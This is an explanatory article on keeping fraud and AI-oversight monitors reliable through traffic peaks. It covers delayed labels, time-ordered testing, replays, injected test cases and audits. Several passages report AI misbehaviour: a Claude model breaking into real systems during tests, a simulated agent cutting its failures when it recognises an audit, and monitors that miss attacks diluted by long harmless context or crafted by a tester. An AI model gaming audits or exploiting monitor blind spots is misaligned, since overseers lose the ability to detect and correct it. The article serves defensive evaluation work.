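Insurers typically investigate only the claims most likely to be fraudulent. Simulations by Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, suggest that a model updated only on those claims can fail to reach the right estimates, however many it processes. The model did learn correctly when the insurer picked claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. Random selection catches somewhat less fraud now but produces a better model later, so an operator should use it in quiet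 weeks, when reviewers have time to spare.

Reviewers check a smaller share of sessions during a surge. The invented company's reviewers give verdicts on about one session in 4,600 on an ordinary day, but only one in 12,000 on launch day. If they pick alerts at random, the model also has about 3 harmful sessions to learn from instead of 16.

### Separate models for the two kinds of label

*Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to use both verdicts, which are recent but few, and delayed labels, which are plentiful but old. A few hundred verdicts have little influence when they are combined with many other payments in a single training set, so the researchers trained one random forest on the verdicts and another on the delayed labels, then averaged the two probabilities of fraud.

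The researchers tested this by replaying past card payments day by day. Each day, the model ranked the payments, and the researchers revealed the true labels of the 100 riskiest and retrained the forests. They revealed all other labels after seven days. One dataset held 21.8 million payments from September 2013 to January 2014, and the other held 7.6 million from 44 days in 2014. With separate forests, an average of 70 of every 100 alerts in the 2013 data were fraudulent, compared with 56 when one forest learned from all the labels. In the 2014 data, the figures were 66 and 56.

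In their 2018 study, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues counted cards instead of payments, because investigators deal with a whole card at once. They also extended the second dataset to ten months and 54.8 million payments. The table shows how many fraudulent cards each method found per 100 checked.

| Training data | 2013 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and delayed labels in separate forests | 35 | 37 |
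| Verdicts only | 32 | 32 |
| Both kinds of label in one forest | 22 | 25 |
| Delayed labels only | 21 | 25 |
| Correct labels for every payment of the past week | 25 | 30 |

Separating the labels found about 50% more fraudulent cards than mixing them. It also beat the method in the last row, which no real team could use because it needs the true label of every payment immediately. The forest in that row ranked payments better overall, with a ranking score of 0.96 compared with 0.87 to 0.89 for the forest trained only on verdicts. But investigators see only the top of the list, where the model has to tell fraud from honest payments that look suspicious, and most verdicts are on such payments. The forest trained on verdicts also had 15 days of data instead of 7, which may explain part of its lead.

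The bias in the verdicts therefore helps with sorting suspicious cases, even though it hides the misses. When the researchers tried to correct it by giving less weight to the payments most likely to have been selected, the verdict-only forest found 25 or 26 fraudulent cards instead of 32. Those payments were also the most likely to be fraudulent, so the correction gave less weight to the most useful examples. This test also used a different kind of random forest, which may explain part of the drop.

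The researchers also tried adjusting the weights of the two forests every day based on their recent performance, but nothing beat a plain average. Even choosing each day's best weight in hindsight improved the results only minimally.

In the 2013 data, precision fell substantially in December, which the 2015 paper attributes to changes in how cardholders shop before Christmas. A smaller share of fraudulent transactions could also have contributed. The separate forests outperformed the single forest throughout. To test a more abrupt change, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues joined data from October 2013 directly to data from September 2014. Frauds per 100 alerts fell from 79 to 59 with separate forests and from 76 to 39 with a single forest.

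### What later studies confirmed and changed

Two later studies are not fully independent of the earlier work, because they share some of its researchers and used data from Worldline, the payments company that employed one of Dal Pozzolo's co-authors. Both left out the investigators' verdicts, so they didn't retest the main finding.

*Assessment of catastrophic forgetting in continual credit card fraud detection* (Lebichot, Siblini and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of updating neural networks on 50 million online payments. Over 70 test days, a network left unchanged found 20.5 fraudulent cards per 100 checked. Retraining it from scratch every day raised this to 22.6. Updating it each day with only the newest labelled payments gave 23.0 and took about a tenth of the computing time.

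Such updates can erase older knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Lebichot and colleagues measured it by testing each updated network again on earlier days. A network that found 30 of a day's fraudulent cards when that day's labels had just come in, but only 24 after two more months of updates, would have lost 20%. Simple daily updating caused a lot of forgetting. Updating only the last layer caused less, and a network updated this way found 25.0 cards. Averaging ten such networks gave 25.4. Replaying old payments during training also reduced forgetting. However, the researchers judged that European data protection rules would prevent this in a live system, so a team may be able to keep last Christmas's model but not the payments it was trained on.

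Paldino, Lebichot and colleagues (2022), in *The role of diversity and ensemble learning in credit card fraud detection*, tested whether old models are worth keeping. They used payments from two countries and counted the frauds per 100 alerts:

| Method | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One forest, trained once | 10.6 | 25.2 |
| One forest, retrained daily | 14.4 | 24.4 |
| Average of the last seven daily forests | 30.7 | 51.3 |
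| Average of seven, with old ones dropped at random | 31.1 | 51.7 |
| Average of seven, kept for making different mistakes | 31.1 | 52.5 |

Averaging seven forests doubled the results, but the choice of forests made little difference. Each forest had only ten trees, and forests from consecutive days shared 29 of their 30 days of training data, so most of the gain probably came from having more trees, not from retaining information about older behaviour. Keeping varied forests worked clearly better on artificial data in which the typical amounts of fraudulent payments followed the same weekly sequence every month.

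The real payments were made from April to September 2018, so they don't cover Christmas. Lebichot and colleagues also left Christmas patterns to future work. None of these studies shows whether a model saved from one Christmas helps during the next one.

### Freezing, retraining, reusing or combining

An operator approaching a peak has four main choices, each with its own way of failing:

| Choice | Main failure during the peak | Main failure afterwards |
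|---|---|---|
| Freeze the current model | Flags harmless peak behaviour | Becomes outdated if the freeze lasts |
| Retrain on recent weeks | Has few or no labels from the peak | Learns from the peak once it is over |
| Reuse the last peak's model | Misses what has changed since then | Misjudges ordinary days if left in use |
| Combine ordinary and peak models | Can miss harm that only one recognises | Keeps some of the peak's habits |

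#### Freezing

Freezing the model makes a surge easier to interpret, because the operator knows that any jump in alerts comes from a change in the traffic rather than the model. A threshold set on past peaks with the same version of the model also remains usable. A short freeze probably does little harm in ordinary weeks, since a forest trained once did as well as a retrained one over two months in the second country Paldino studied.

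During the peak, the model raises more false alarms because it gives signals whose meaning has changed the same weight as on an ordinary day.

#### Retraining on recent weeks

Retraining can cause the opposite error. Suppose a team waits 30 days for labels and always trains on the latest 30 labelled days. On January 15, it is using a model trained on payments made between November 17 and December 16. In the earlier shop example, paying with several cards was 30 times as common in fraud on ordinary days, but only five times as common on Black Friday. A model that has learned the Black Friday figure understates the evidence sixfold in January.

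Missed fraud is harder to notice than extra false alarms because it appears as disputes only weeks later. The safest course is to save the model from before the peak and restore it when behaviour returns to normal. The team can store the peak's data separately for next year and keep most of it out of the training set for ordinary days.

#### Reusing a model from the last peak

A team can reuse a model saved from an earlier peak without waiting for new labels, if the peaks are alike. A model trained on the 2025 season, for example, would have had almost no data on the AI agents that shopped in 2026.

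*Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) describes a system that stores old classifiers. When conditions change, it compares a stored classifier with one trained since the last change and keeps the more accurate one. A short peak leaves little time for this comparison. If one model finds 35 frauds per 100 alerts and the other finds 25, and investigators check 100 alerts a day from each, the difference would typically be distinguishable from chance after about two days. For the invented company, telling a rate of 13 harmful sessions per 250 alerts from a rate of 10 per 250 would take nine or ten days, about twice as long as its launch.

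The team should therefore choose the live model before the peak and run the other in parallel, without letting it block or flag anything. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes such parallel running as standard practice at large payment processors. Reviewers need to check some of the cases that only the parallel model would have flagged. Otherwise those cases get no quick verdicts, and the comparison favours the live model.

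#### Combining models

Averaging the scores of an ordinary model and a peak model hedges against choosing the wrong one. However, so few payments become alerts that a payment usually needs a high score from both models to be flagged. For example, if the peak model gives a new holiday scam a 98% probability of fraud and the ordinary model gives it 40%, the average is 69%, which ranks below a payment that both models put at 75%. The operator can reserve a few reviews for the payments on which the models disagree most.

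For a short peak, a sensible approach is to freeze the main model and train a small second model on each day's verdicts. This follows evidence from Dal Pozzolo and colleagues that recent verdicts help most when kept separate. If the second model goes wrong, the operator can switch it off without changing the main model.

### Why AI oversight has fewer labels

AI oversight has almost no equivalent of disputed charges, so treating undisputed cases as harmless becomes dangerous. If the invented company applied that rule to launch day, after reviewers had read alerts at random, it would record about 17 of the 20 harmful sessions as harmless. A model retrained on those records would learn that sessions like these are mostly safe. The company should at least leave unread alerts out of its training data.

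Confirmed cases are also few for OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents, which raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, some of which may have been false. By comparison, the 2013 payments that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied contain about 304 frauds a day, or more than 9,000 a month. OpenAI's monitor is a general language model, which can work from written instructions instead of thousands of examples. An operator might update such a monitor by rewriting its instructions or replacing the underlying model, but still needs labeled cases to check whether the change helped.

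The monitored AI system may also change between peaks. A developer can replace the model behind all its agents overnight, whereas most cardholders are the same people from one Christmas to the next. Last year's labels then describe a system that behaved differently from the current one. Labels for users' harmful requests probably carry over better than labels for a model's own misbehaviour, because many of the users will be the same.

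Mixing old and new records can also teach a classifier the wrong distinction. If the harmful examples all come from the old AI model and the harmless ones mostly from the new, the classifier can do well in training just by recognising the old model. It would then treat almost anything the new model did as safe. The operator should include harmless sessions from the old model too, so that the classifier can't use the model's identity to predict harm.

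Before a surge, AI developers can run their new model on last year's peak tasks in a closed test environment, which gives them examples of the new system doing peak work. Fraud teams can't do this, because a bank can't repeat last Christmas with this year's customers. Last year's tasks won't include whatever is new this year, and recorded replies from users may not fit what the new agent does.

### What can stand in for labels

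Without labels, an operator can detect a change in the activity but not a change in which activity is harmful, unless the two happen together. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reviews several studies that reach this conclusion. A model's confidence in its own scores is a poor substitute for labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that confidence-based methods typically overestimate performance when the meaning of the evidence changes. The operator therefore needs judgements from a source other than the model.

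#### Random review

A random sample avoids the bias of reviewing only high-scoring sessions and provides up-to-date examples of harmless activity, but it includes almost no examples of harm. At 25 sessions a day and the invented company's ordinary base rate, reviewers would find a harmful session about once every five and a half years.

Its results also age. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proved that past labels alone can't guarantee anything about today's risk. Two situations can match in every label received so far, yet all of today's automatically approved payments could be genuine in one and fraudulent in the other. The operator has to assume a limit on how fast risk can change, then add an allowance for the age of the evidence:

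highest plausible past rate + (daily change allowed × average age in days) ≤ permitted rate.

Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that a fault affects no more than 1% of unflagged sessions. If it makes no allowance for change, 299 random reviews that find no fault are enough. If the rate could rise by 0.05 percentage points a day and the reviews are 14 days old on average, the company must allow for a rise of 0.7 points. The reviews must then show that the rate was no more than 0.3%, which takes 998 reviews with no fault. At an average age of 20 days, the allowance would take up the whole 1%, and no number of reviews would be enough. A launch calls for a larger daily allowance, so reviews from the weeks before it go out of date quickly.

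#### Rescoring with newer monitors

An operator that keeps its records can run a newer monitor on them, as Anthropic did with the contractor chats that its filters had missed. People can then check what it flags, which can reveal harm that nobody reported.

Comparing two monitors also gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose reviewers confirmed 16 harmful sessions flagged by the old monitor and 15 flagged by the new one, with 12 in both groups. The old monitor caught 12 of the new one's 15, or 80%. If it caught 80% of all harmful sessions, there were 16 / 0.8 = 20, including one that neither monitor flagged. But the estimate assumes that the monitors' misses are unrelated. If the monitors are similar language models, the true number is probably higher.

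A new monitor trained on an older one's alerts can also inherit its mistakes. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated company tasks for AI agents, includes one in which the agent must find couriers who steal orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used past decisions by the company's risk software, along with confirmed theft cases, as its labels. It built several statistical models and reached a ranking score of 0.932 on later data, but the score measured agreement with those kinds of labels rather than success at finding thieves. The instructions had recommended the labels, so the result doesn't show that Astra would have chosen them unprompted. A developer who trains a new monitor on old alerts could likewise get an excellent score for a monitor that misses the same cases as the old one.

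#### Incident reports

Reports from users and staff are the closest equivalent to disputed charges, because they can reveal harm that the monitor scored low. People are more likely to report visible damage. Someone will probably notice an agent that deletes other people's jobs, but perhaps not one that quietly copies a file. When a report comes in, the operator should search its stored records for similar sessions, which can turn one labelled example into several. Some incidents come to light only months later, so the operator should keep the full records of a launch until well after it ends, where privacy rules allow.

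## Testing a monitor across a whole cycle

With stored records and labels from past peaks, an operator can test a monitor before the next one. A test on ordinary days isn't enough, because the invented company catches 80% of harmful sessions on those days and far fewer during a launch. The full test has four steps:

1. Train the monitor on past data and test it on later data.
2. Report results separately for ordinary days, the peak and the weeks after it.
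3. Replay a past peak through the whole chain, from scoring to review, at the volume forecast for the next peak.
4. Insert test cases on ordinary days, at the peak and just after it.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

Developers often test a classifier by shuffling all their data, training on most of it and testing on the rest. The classifier can then train on data from later than the cases it is tested on, which could not happen in real use. Suppose thieves make 200 fraudulent payments at a shop from Black Friday onwards, half with familiar tricks and half with a new one. The shop's monitor catches 90% of fraud that uses a trick from its training data and 30% of other fraud.

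If the shop shuffles its payments and trains the monitor on 80% of them, the training data includes about 80 examples of the new trick, and the monitor seems to catch 90% of all fraud. If the shop trains it only on payments made before Black Friday, the monitor catches 90% of the familiar half of the fraud and 30% of the new half, or 60% overall. The shop would have seen this 60% rate when the sales began.

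In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be by testing two published malware detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines precision and detection rate and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

| How they split the apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Dates shuffled | 0.91 | 0.83 |
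| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmful and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and shuffling puts at least one member of nearly every family into the training data. In the third row, a detector can score well just by telling old apps from new ones, for example by which programming interfaces they use.

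Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a fair test. All training data must be older than all test data, harmful and harmless cases must come from the same period, and the test data must contain a realistic share of harmful cases. The last condition matters even when the dates are in order. MaMaDroid scored 0.96 instead of 0.32 when malware made up 90% of the apps in both training and testing.

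Later work suggests that the damage from shuffling varies widely. Roth's *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that shuffling raised the ranking score by only 0.023 on average across 14 datasets with genuine dates, and by almost nothing where the data did not really change over time. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026) reports that shuffling company purchasing records raised the best models' Matthews correlation coefficient by 0.08 to 0.12. The effect is probably largest where attackers reuse their tools, as malware writers do. Keeping data in time order takes an operator little effort, so it is worth doing in every test, but most of the card-fraud methods reviewed in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025) did not do so.

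A monitor can perform much worse on later data than it did in validation. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), a fraud model's ranking score fell from 0.977 on validation data to 0.853 on later transactions. Its average precision, which summarises precision across thresholds, fell from 0.925 to 0.537, perhaps partly because fraud became rarer in the later period.

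The operator has to choose the right date for each case. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia et al., 2025) recommends sorting apps by when they appeared in an app market, because old malware often resurfaces years after it was written. For a monitor, the equivalent is the date it would have received the case. Labels also need arrival dates, because a model meant to represent what the team could have used on November 20 must be trained only on labels that had arrived by then.

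The operator must also fix the threshold and choose the model without looking at the test period, as *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) argues. Roth found that picking the best of several models by their test results raised the ranking score by an average of 0.040, and raised it in 92% of datasets. Much of that gain was luck, which matters more in small samples, such as a peak with few known harmful cases.

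### How a yearly average hides a bad week

Suppose the invented company has one five-day launch a year, and its reviewers randomly choose which alerts to check. They catch 80% of harmful sessions on the 360 normal days and about 16% on the five launch days.

| Period and method | Share of harmful sessions caught |
|---|---|
| Whole year, counting each harmful session once | 79.1% |
| Whole year, weighting each day by its number of sessions | 77.5% |
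| The month of the launch | 70% |
| The launch itself | 16% |

Nobody who saw only the yearly figure would suspect a problem. Even the monthly figure looks like a modest dip.

The standard summaries in malware research have the same weakness. Pendlebury and colleagues proposed "area under time", which averages a detector's monthly scores over the test period. Their calculation gives the first and last months half the weight of the others. An operator who tests from January to December would therefore give the Christmas month half the weight of June.

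In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) object that area under time ignores how many cases each period contains. They compared 30 Windows malware detectors on programs collected five years after the training data, and weighted each four-month period by its number of programs. This method gives busy periods more influence, but the company's launch would still get only 4% of the weight, because it accounts for only 4% of the year's sessions.

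Test periods should also follow the calendar. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) trains a fraud model on the earliest 60% of transactions and divides the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054 each. Equal windows make the statistics easy to compare, but a peak could be split between two windows or fill only a small part of one. An operator should use at least three periods, covering ordinary days, the peak and the weeks after it, even though they differ in size.

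The best comparison for a peak is often the same peak a year earlier. *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems* (2026) describes models used to warn businesses when a customer is buying less. If the training labels compare each period with the one just before it, the model partly learns seasonal changes instead of real decline. In one test, using labels that compared each period with the same season a year earlier raised the ranking score from 0.643 to 0.764. Similarly, an operator can learn little from a fall in alerts after Christmas without checking what happened the previous January.

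### Why a larger audit can make this worse

A bigger sample doesn't help if the operator draws it from the whole year. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) simulates an audit of an AI system that must fail on no more than 5% of tasks. The system failed on 15% of the tasks in one subgroup, three times the limit, but that subgroup made up only 1% of all tasks. It failed on 2% of the rest, so its overall failure rate was about 2.1%.

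The system passed an audit of 400 randomly chosen tasks if the audit found 11 failures or fewer, which happened with probability 0.849. With 1,600 tasks, the probability of passing rose to 1.000. The larger audit correctly gave more confidence that the average failure rate was below the limit, but that average did not measure the failure rate in the subgroup. An audit of 400 tasks would contain about four from the subgroup.

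A five-day launch takes up 1.4% of a year, so an audit can easily miss a peak that short. If the company sampled the same number of sessions every day, an audit of 400 sessions would include five or six from the launch. If failures also followed deVadoss's pattern, the audit would pass with a probability of about 0.83.

deVadoss calculates that 312 tasks from the subgroup are enough to give an acceptable subgroup an 80% chance of passing its own audit. Getting that many by sampling everything in proportion would take 31,200 tasks. For a peak of 1.4%, the total would be about 22,800. The company can avoid nearly all of this work because it knows the date, so it can draw 312 sessions directly from the launch. An operator who doesn't know which subgroup is failing has no such shortcut.

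These are simulations with chosen failure rates, but the arithmetic applies to any small group, including one within a peak. For example, a launch result that combines all customers could hide a failure that affects only users of the new feature.

### Replaying a past peak at higher volume

Tests on stored data usually measure how accurately the monitor scores cases, but not whether it can score them fast enough or whether reviewers can keep up with the alerts. A replay tests the whole process, from scoring to review, by feeding records from a past peak through a copy of it, hour by hour, at the volume expected for the next peak.

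The company's smaller past launch doubled its traffic, with 1,000,000 usual and 1,000,000 additional sessions a day. To reach the forecast of 3,000,000, the operator should combine one day's usual sessions with the additional sessions from two days of that launch. Running each session one and a half times would also reach 3,000,000, but half of them would be usual sessions instead of a third. At the false-alarm rates assumed earlier, copying sessions this way would produce 1,050 false alarms instead of 1,200. The copies would also be identical, so any step that merges duplicate alerts would look far too effective.

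The procedure is then:

1. Disconnect the copy from everything that acts on the world, so that nobody blocks a real card or phones a real customer.
2. Run it at the central forecast, then at the high one.
3. Count the sessions sent in and the valid scores that come out.
4. Give one shift of reviewers that shift's share of the alerts, and time them.
5. Increase the volume until something fails, and record what failed and when.

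In step 3, the company would find that its monitor can score only half of the launch sessions. The company should pick reviewers who did not work on the original launch, because those who did might remember the cases.

A replay can't reproduce how people and agents would have responded to today's monitor. If it blocks an action that went through last year, the recorded agent still carries on as if the action hadn't been blocked. The records also come from last year's AI model, so the company should add sessions from the new model's early release.

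Anthropic ran a search of this general kind on about 481 million stored transcripts after finding a fourth case in which a Claude model had broken into real systems during tests. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the four known incidents again. This is a useful check, but a weak one, because Anthropic designed the search after learning about them. The search also didn't have to keep up with live traffic, so it provides little evidence of how a monitor would perform in a surge.

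### Inserting test cases in each season

Replays contain few known harmful sessions, so they can't measure the detection rate well. To measure it, the operator needs to inject test cases at the start of the chain, before the monitor scores anything. For each case, the operator records whether the monitor scored it, whether it became an alert, whether a reviewer read it, whether the reviewer recognised it as harmful, and how long that took.

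The test cases should be equally difficult in each season, or a difference in results between seasons might only reflect a difference between the cases. One way to achieve this is to write all the cases in advance and assign them to seasons at random. The weeks after the peak need their own cases because a self-adjusting threshold may still be too high and reviewers may be tired or busy with a backlog.

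A few people outside the review team should hold the list of test cases, so they can stop any response that would affect a real customer. Afterwards, they must remove the cases from the training data and from counts of real harm.

How many cases are needed depends on how small a difference the operator wants to detect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the detection rates in two seasons and *p̄* is their average, each season needs about

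*n* = (1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing one that does. To tell a rate of 80% from one of 60%, the average is 70% and the formula gives

*n* = (1.27 + 0.53)² / 0.2² = 3.24 / 0.04 = 81.

The company therefore needs about 81 test cases per season, or 243 for three seasons. Telling 80% from 70% would take about 290 per season, while telling 80% from 40% would take only 22. Anthropic inserted five cases in its April test, far fewer than any of these numbers.

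Over a five-day launch, 81 test cases come to about 16 a day. If reviewers start with the highest scores, they will read ten or eleven of these a day, which takes little of their time. But they would otherwise see only about 13 harmful sessions a day, so the test nearly doubles how often they see one. The visual-search experiments suggest that reviewers may therefore miss fewer harmful sessions than they would without the test. The company can keep the test representative by inserting cases at the same rate in every launch, so that the test conditions become the normal ones.

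### Why one peak says little about the next

With enough test cases, the company can measure its detection rate during this launch quite precisely. But, as with thresholds, more cases from one launch can't show how different the next one will be.

Suppose the true detection rate varies from launch to launch with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 81 cases from one launch, the standard error of the measured rate is 4.4 points if the true rate is 80%. As a prediction for the next launch, however, it has a typical error of

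√(10² + 10² + 4.4²) = 14.8 points.

One of the tens is included because this launch may have been unusual, and the other because the next launch may be unusual. Testing a hundred times as many cases (8,100) would still leave an error of 14.1 points. Spreading the original 81 cases over three launches would reduce it to 12.4.

Chow and colleagues found large variation of this kind, which they call "temporal luck". They trained Android malware detectors on one year's apps and tested them on the next year's. The table gives the average F1 scores for two of the detectors on one dataset.

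| Test year | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Someone who had tested MalScan for three years would have expected a score of about 0.47 in the fourth year and been sure that Drebin was better. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the average and standard deviation over several periods. Drebin's average is 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and MalScan's is 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

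Performance doesn't always keep declining with time, either. *McNdroid* (2026) tested detectors trained on 2013 apps. They did much worse on later apps, but their results on apps from 2018 to 2025 were not always worse than on those from 2016 and 2017. An operator therefore can't assume that last year's peak is always a better guide than the peak before it.

Retrained monitors still need new tests. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the original malware work, reports that even retrained classifiers may perform inconsistently over time. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compared ways to keep a model reliable through a known cycle that made it less accurate. Building the cycle into the model helped but required more human reviews, and rechecking the threshold in every period was the better option.

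### Whether test cases resemble real harm

A detection rate measured with test cases applies only to harm that resembles those cases. In Anthropic's April results, the monitor that reads only the model's output flagged 72% of artificial reasoning texts written to sound misaligned. The monitor that also reads the context flagged all the artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour. But it flagged almost no attacks when an outside tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used the best strategy they had found.

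Session length also affects how much a monitor catches. On a set of difficult cases, the context-reading monitor flagged 87%. This fell to 63% when 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless activity were added before the harmful part, and to 32% when another 200,000 were added after it. Anthropic notes that the last test is less like its real system, which checks a long session many times. Still, if launch sessions are longer than usual, the company's test cases for the launch should be longer too.

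Real incidents are the best models for test cases, especially incidents that the monitor missed. Monitors may miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Test cases based only on past alerts would leave out everything the monitor missed. A company should also ask someone who doesn't know the monitor's instructions to write some of the cases, and report results for easy and difficult cases separately.

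Reviewers may recognise some cases as tests. Suppose they recognise half of them and mark all of those as harmful, but mark only 60% of the others as harmful. The measured detection rate is then 80%, although their true rate is 60%. The company can check for this by asking reviewers at the end of each shift which cases they think were tests. If they label test cases as tests more often than they do real cases, the test cases aren't convincing enough. Typical giveaways are invented customer names, missing account history and a burst of harmful sessions on a Monday morning.

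An AI agent may also behave better when it recognises a test. deVadoss simulated a system that failed on 6% of real tasks, just over the 5% limit, but cut its failures by 60% whenever it recognised an audit. When it recognised every audit, it passed with probability 0.743, compared with 0.002 when the auditor secretly chose ordinary tasks and examined them only afterwards.

The company can use this method for its random sample of sessions, because nothing distinguishes those sessions from others until after the agent has finished. It still needs injected cases to measure the detection rate.

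### What AI developers disclose about their tests

Outsiders can currently judge little of this. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from a 2026 fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research group, examines how companies review their own agents' work after the fact. As far as GovAI knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published information about such monitoring. Both test it by injecting transcripts of synthetic attacks.

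According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. The April test, in which four of five transcripts reached researchers, is a small exception. GovAI also gives little weight to OpenAI's comparison with employees' own reports, because employees may notice only obvious cases.

GovAI recommends that companies:

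1. Report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review.
3. Report the share of those that reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they might face.

Multiplying the first three figures gives a rough estimate of the share of attacks that someone would act on. If a company monitors 90% of outputs, 80% of attacks on monitored outputs reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 75% of those, the result is 54%, well below any of the three figures.

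Companies should provide separate figures for each season, although GovAI does not ask for them. The invented company could follow all five recommendations with yearly averages and still hide what happened during its launch. It would be enough to give the first four figures for ordinary days, for the busiest week of the year and for the two weeks after it, along with the number of test cases in each period. As with daily coverage figures, a company could show these to outside evaluators instead of publishing them. No rule currently requires companies to do either. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard requirements for monitoring or reporting AI incidents.

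### A results table for the invented company

The company should set its pass criteria before the launch, because afterwards managers will be tempted to accept whatever result they get. For ordinary days and the weeks after the launch, the company requires reviewers to recognise at least 57 of the 81 test cases. A chain with a true end-to-end detection rate of 80% would pass about 99% of the time, and one with a rate of 60% would pass about 4% of the time.

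The launch needs a different criterion because the company has rented enough computing power to score nearly every session but still has only 250 reviews a day. It spends 225 on the highest-scored sessions and 25 on a random sample. Even if reviewers recognise every harmful session they read, the company expects to catch only 65% of harmful sessions. It therefore requires the plan to catch at least 47 of the 81 harmful sessions in the test. The plan would pass about 92% of the time if reviewers recognised every harmful session they read, but only about 2% of the time if they missed 30% of them. Managers who find this criterion too low have to pay for more reviewers before the launch.

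The results below are invented, like the company.

| | Four weeks before | Five-day launch | Two weeks after | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions a day | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 | At most 4,500,000, the high forecast |
| Coverage, from an independent count | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.9% | At least 99% |
| Alerts a day, without test cases | 216 | 1,216 | 216 | At most 1,966 at the launch and 225 otherwise |
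| Test cases inserted | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Test cases flagged | 65 | 64 | 65 | None, used for diagnosis |
| Test cases read | 65 | 53 | 65 | None, used for diagnosis |
| **Test cases recognised as harmful** | 63 (78%) | **42 (52%), fail** | 60 (74%) | At least 47 at the launch and 57 otherwise |
| Median time to recognition | 2 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours | At most 6 hours |
| Harmful sessions in the random sample | 0 of 700 | 0 of 125 | 0 of 350 | None |

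The launch fails, although the day-weighted average for the year would be a comfortable 77%. Reviewers never reached 11 of the flagged test cases and dismissed another 11 that they read, so the company needs both more reviewers and better practice before its next launch. The one-hour median leaves out the 39 cases that nobody recognised, so it is not a sign of good work.
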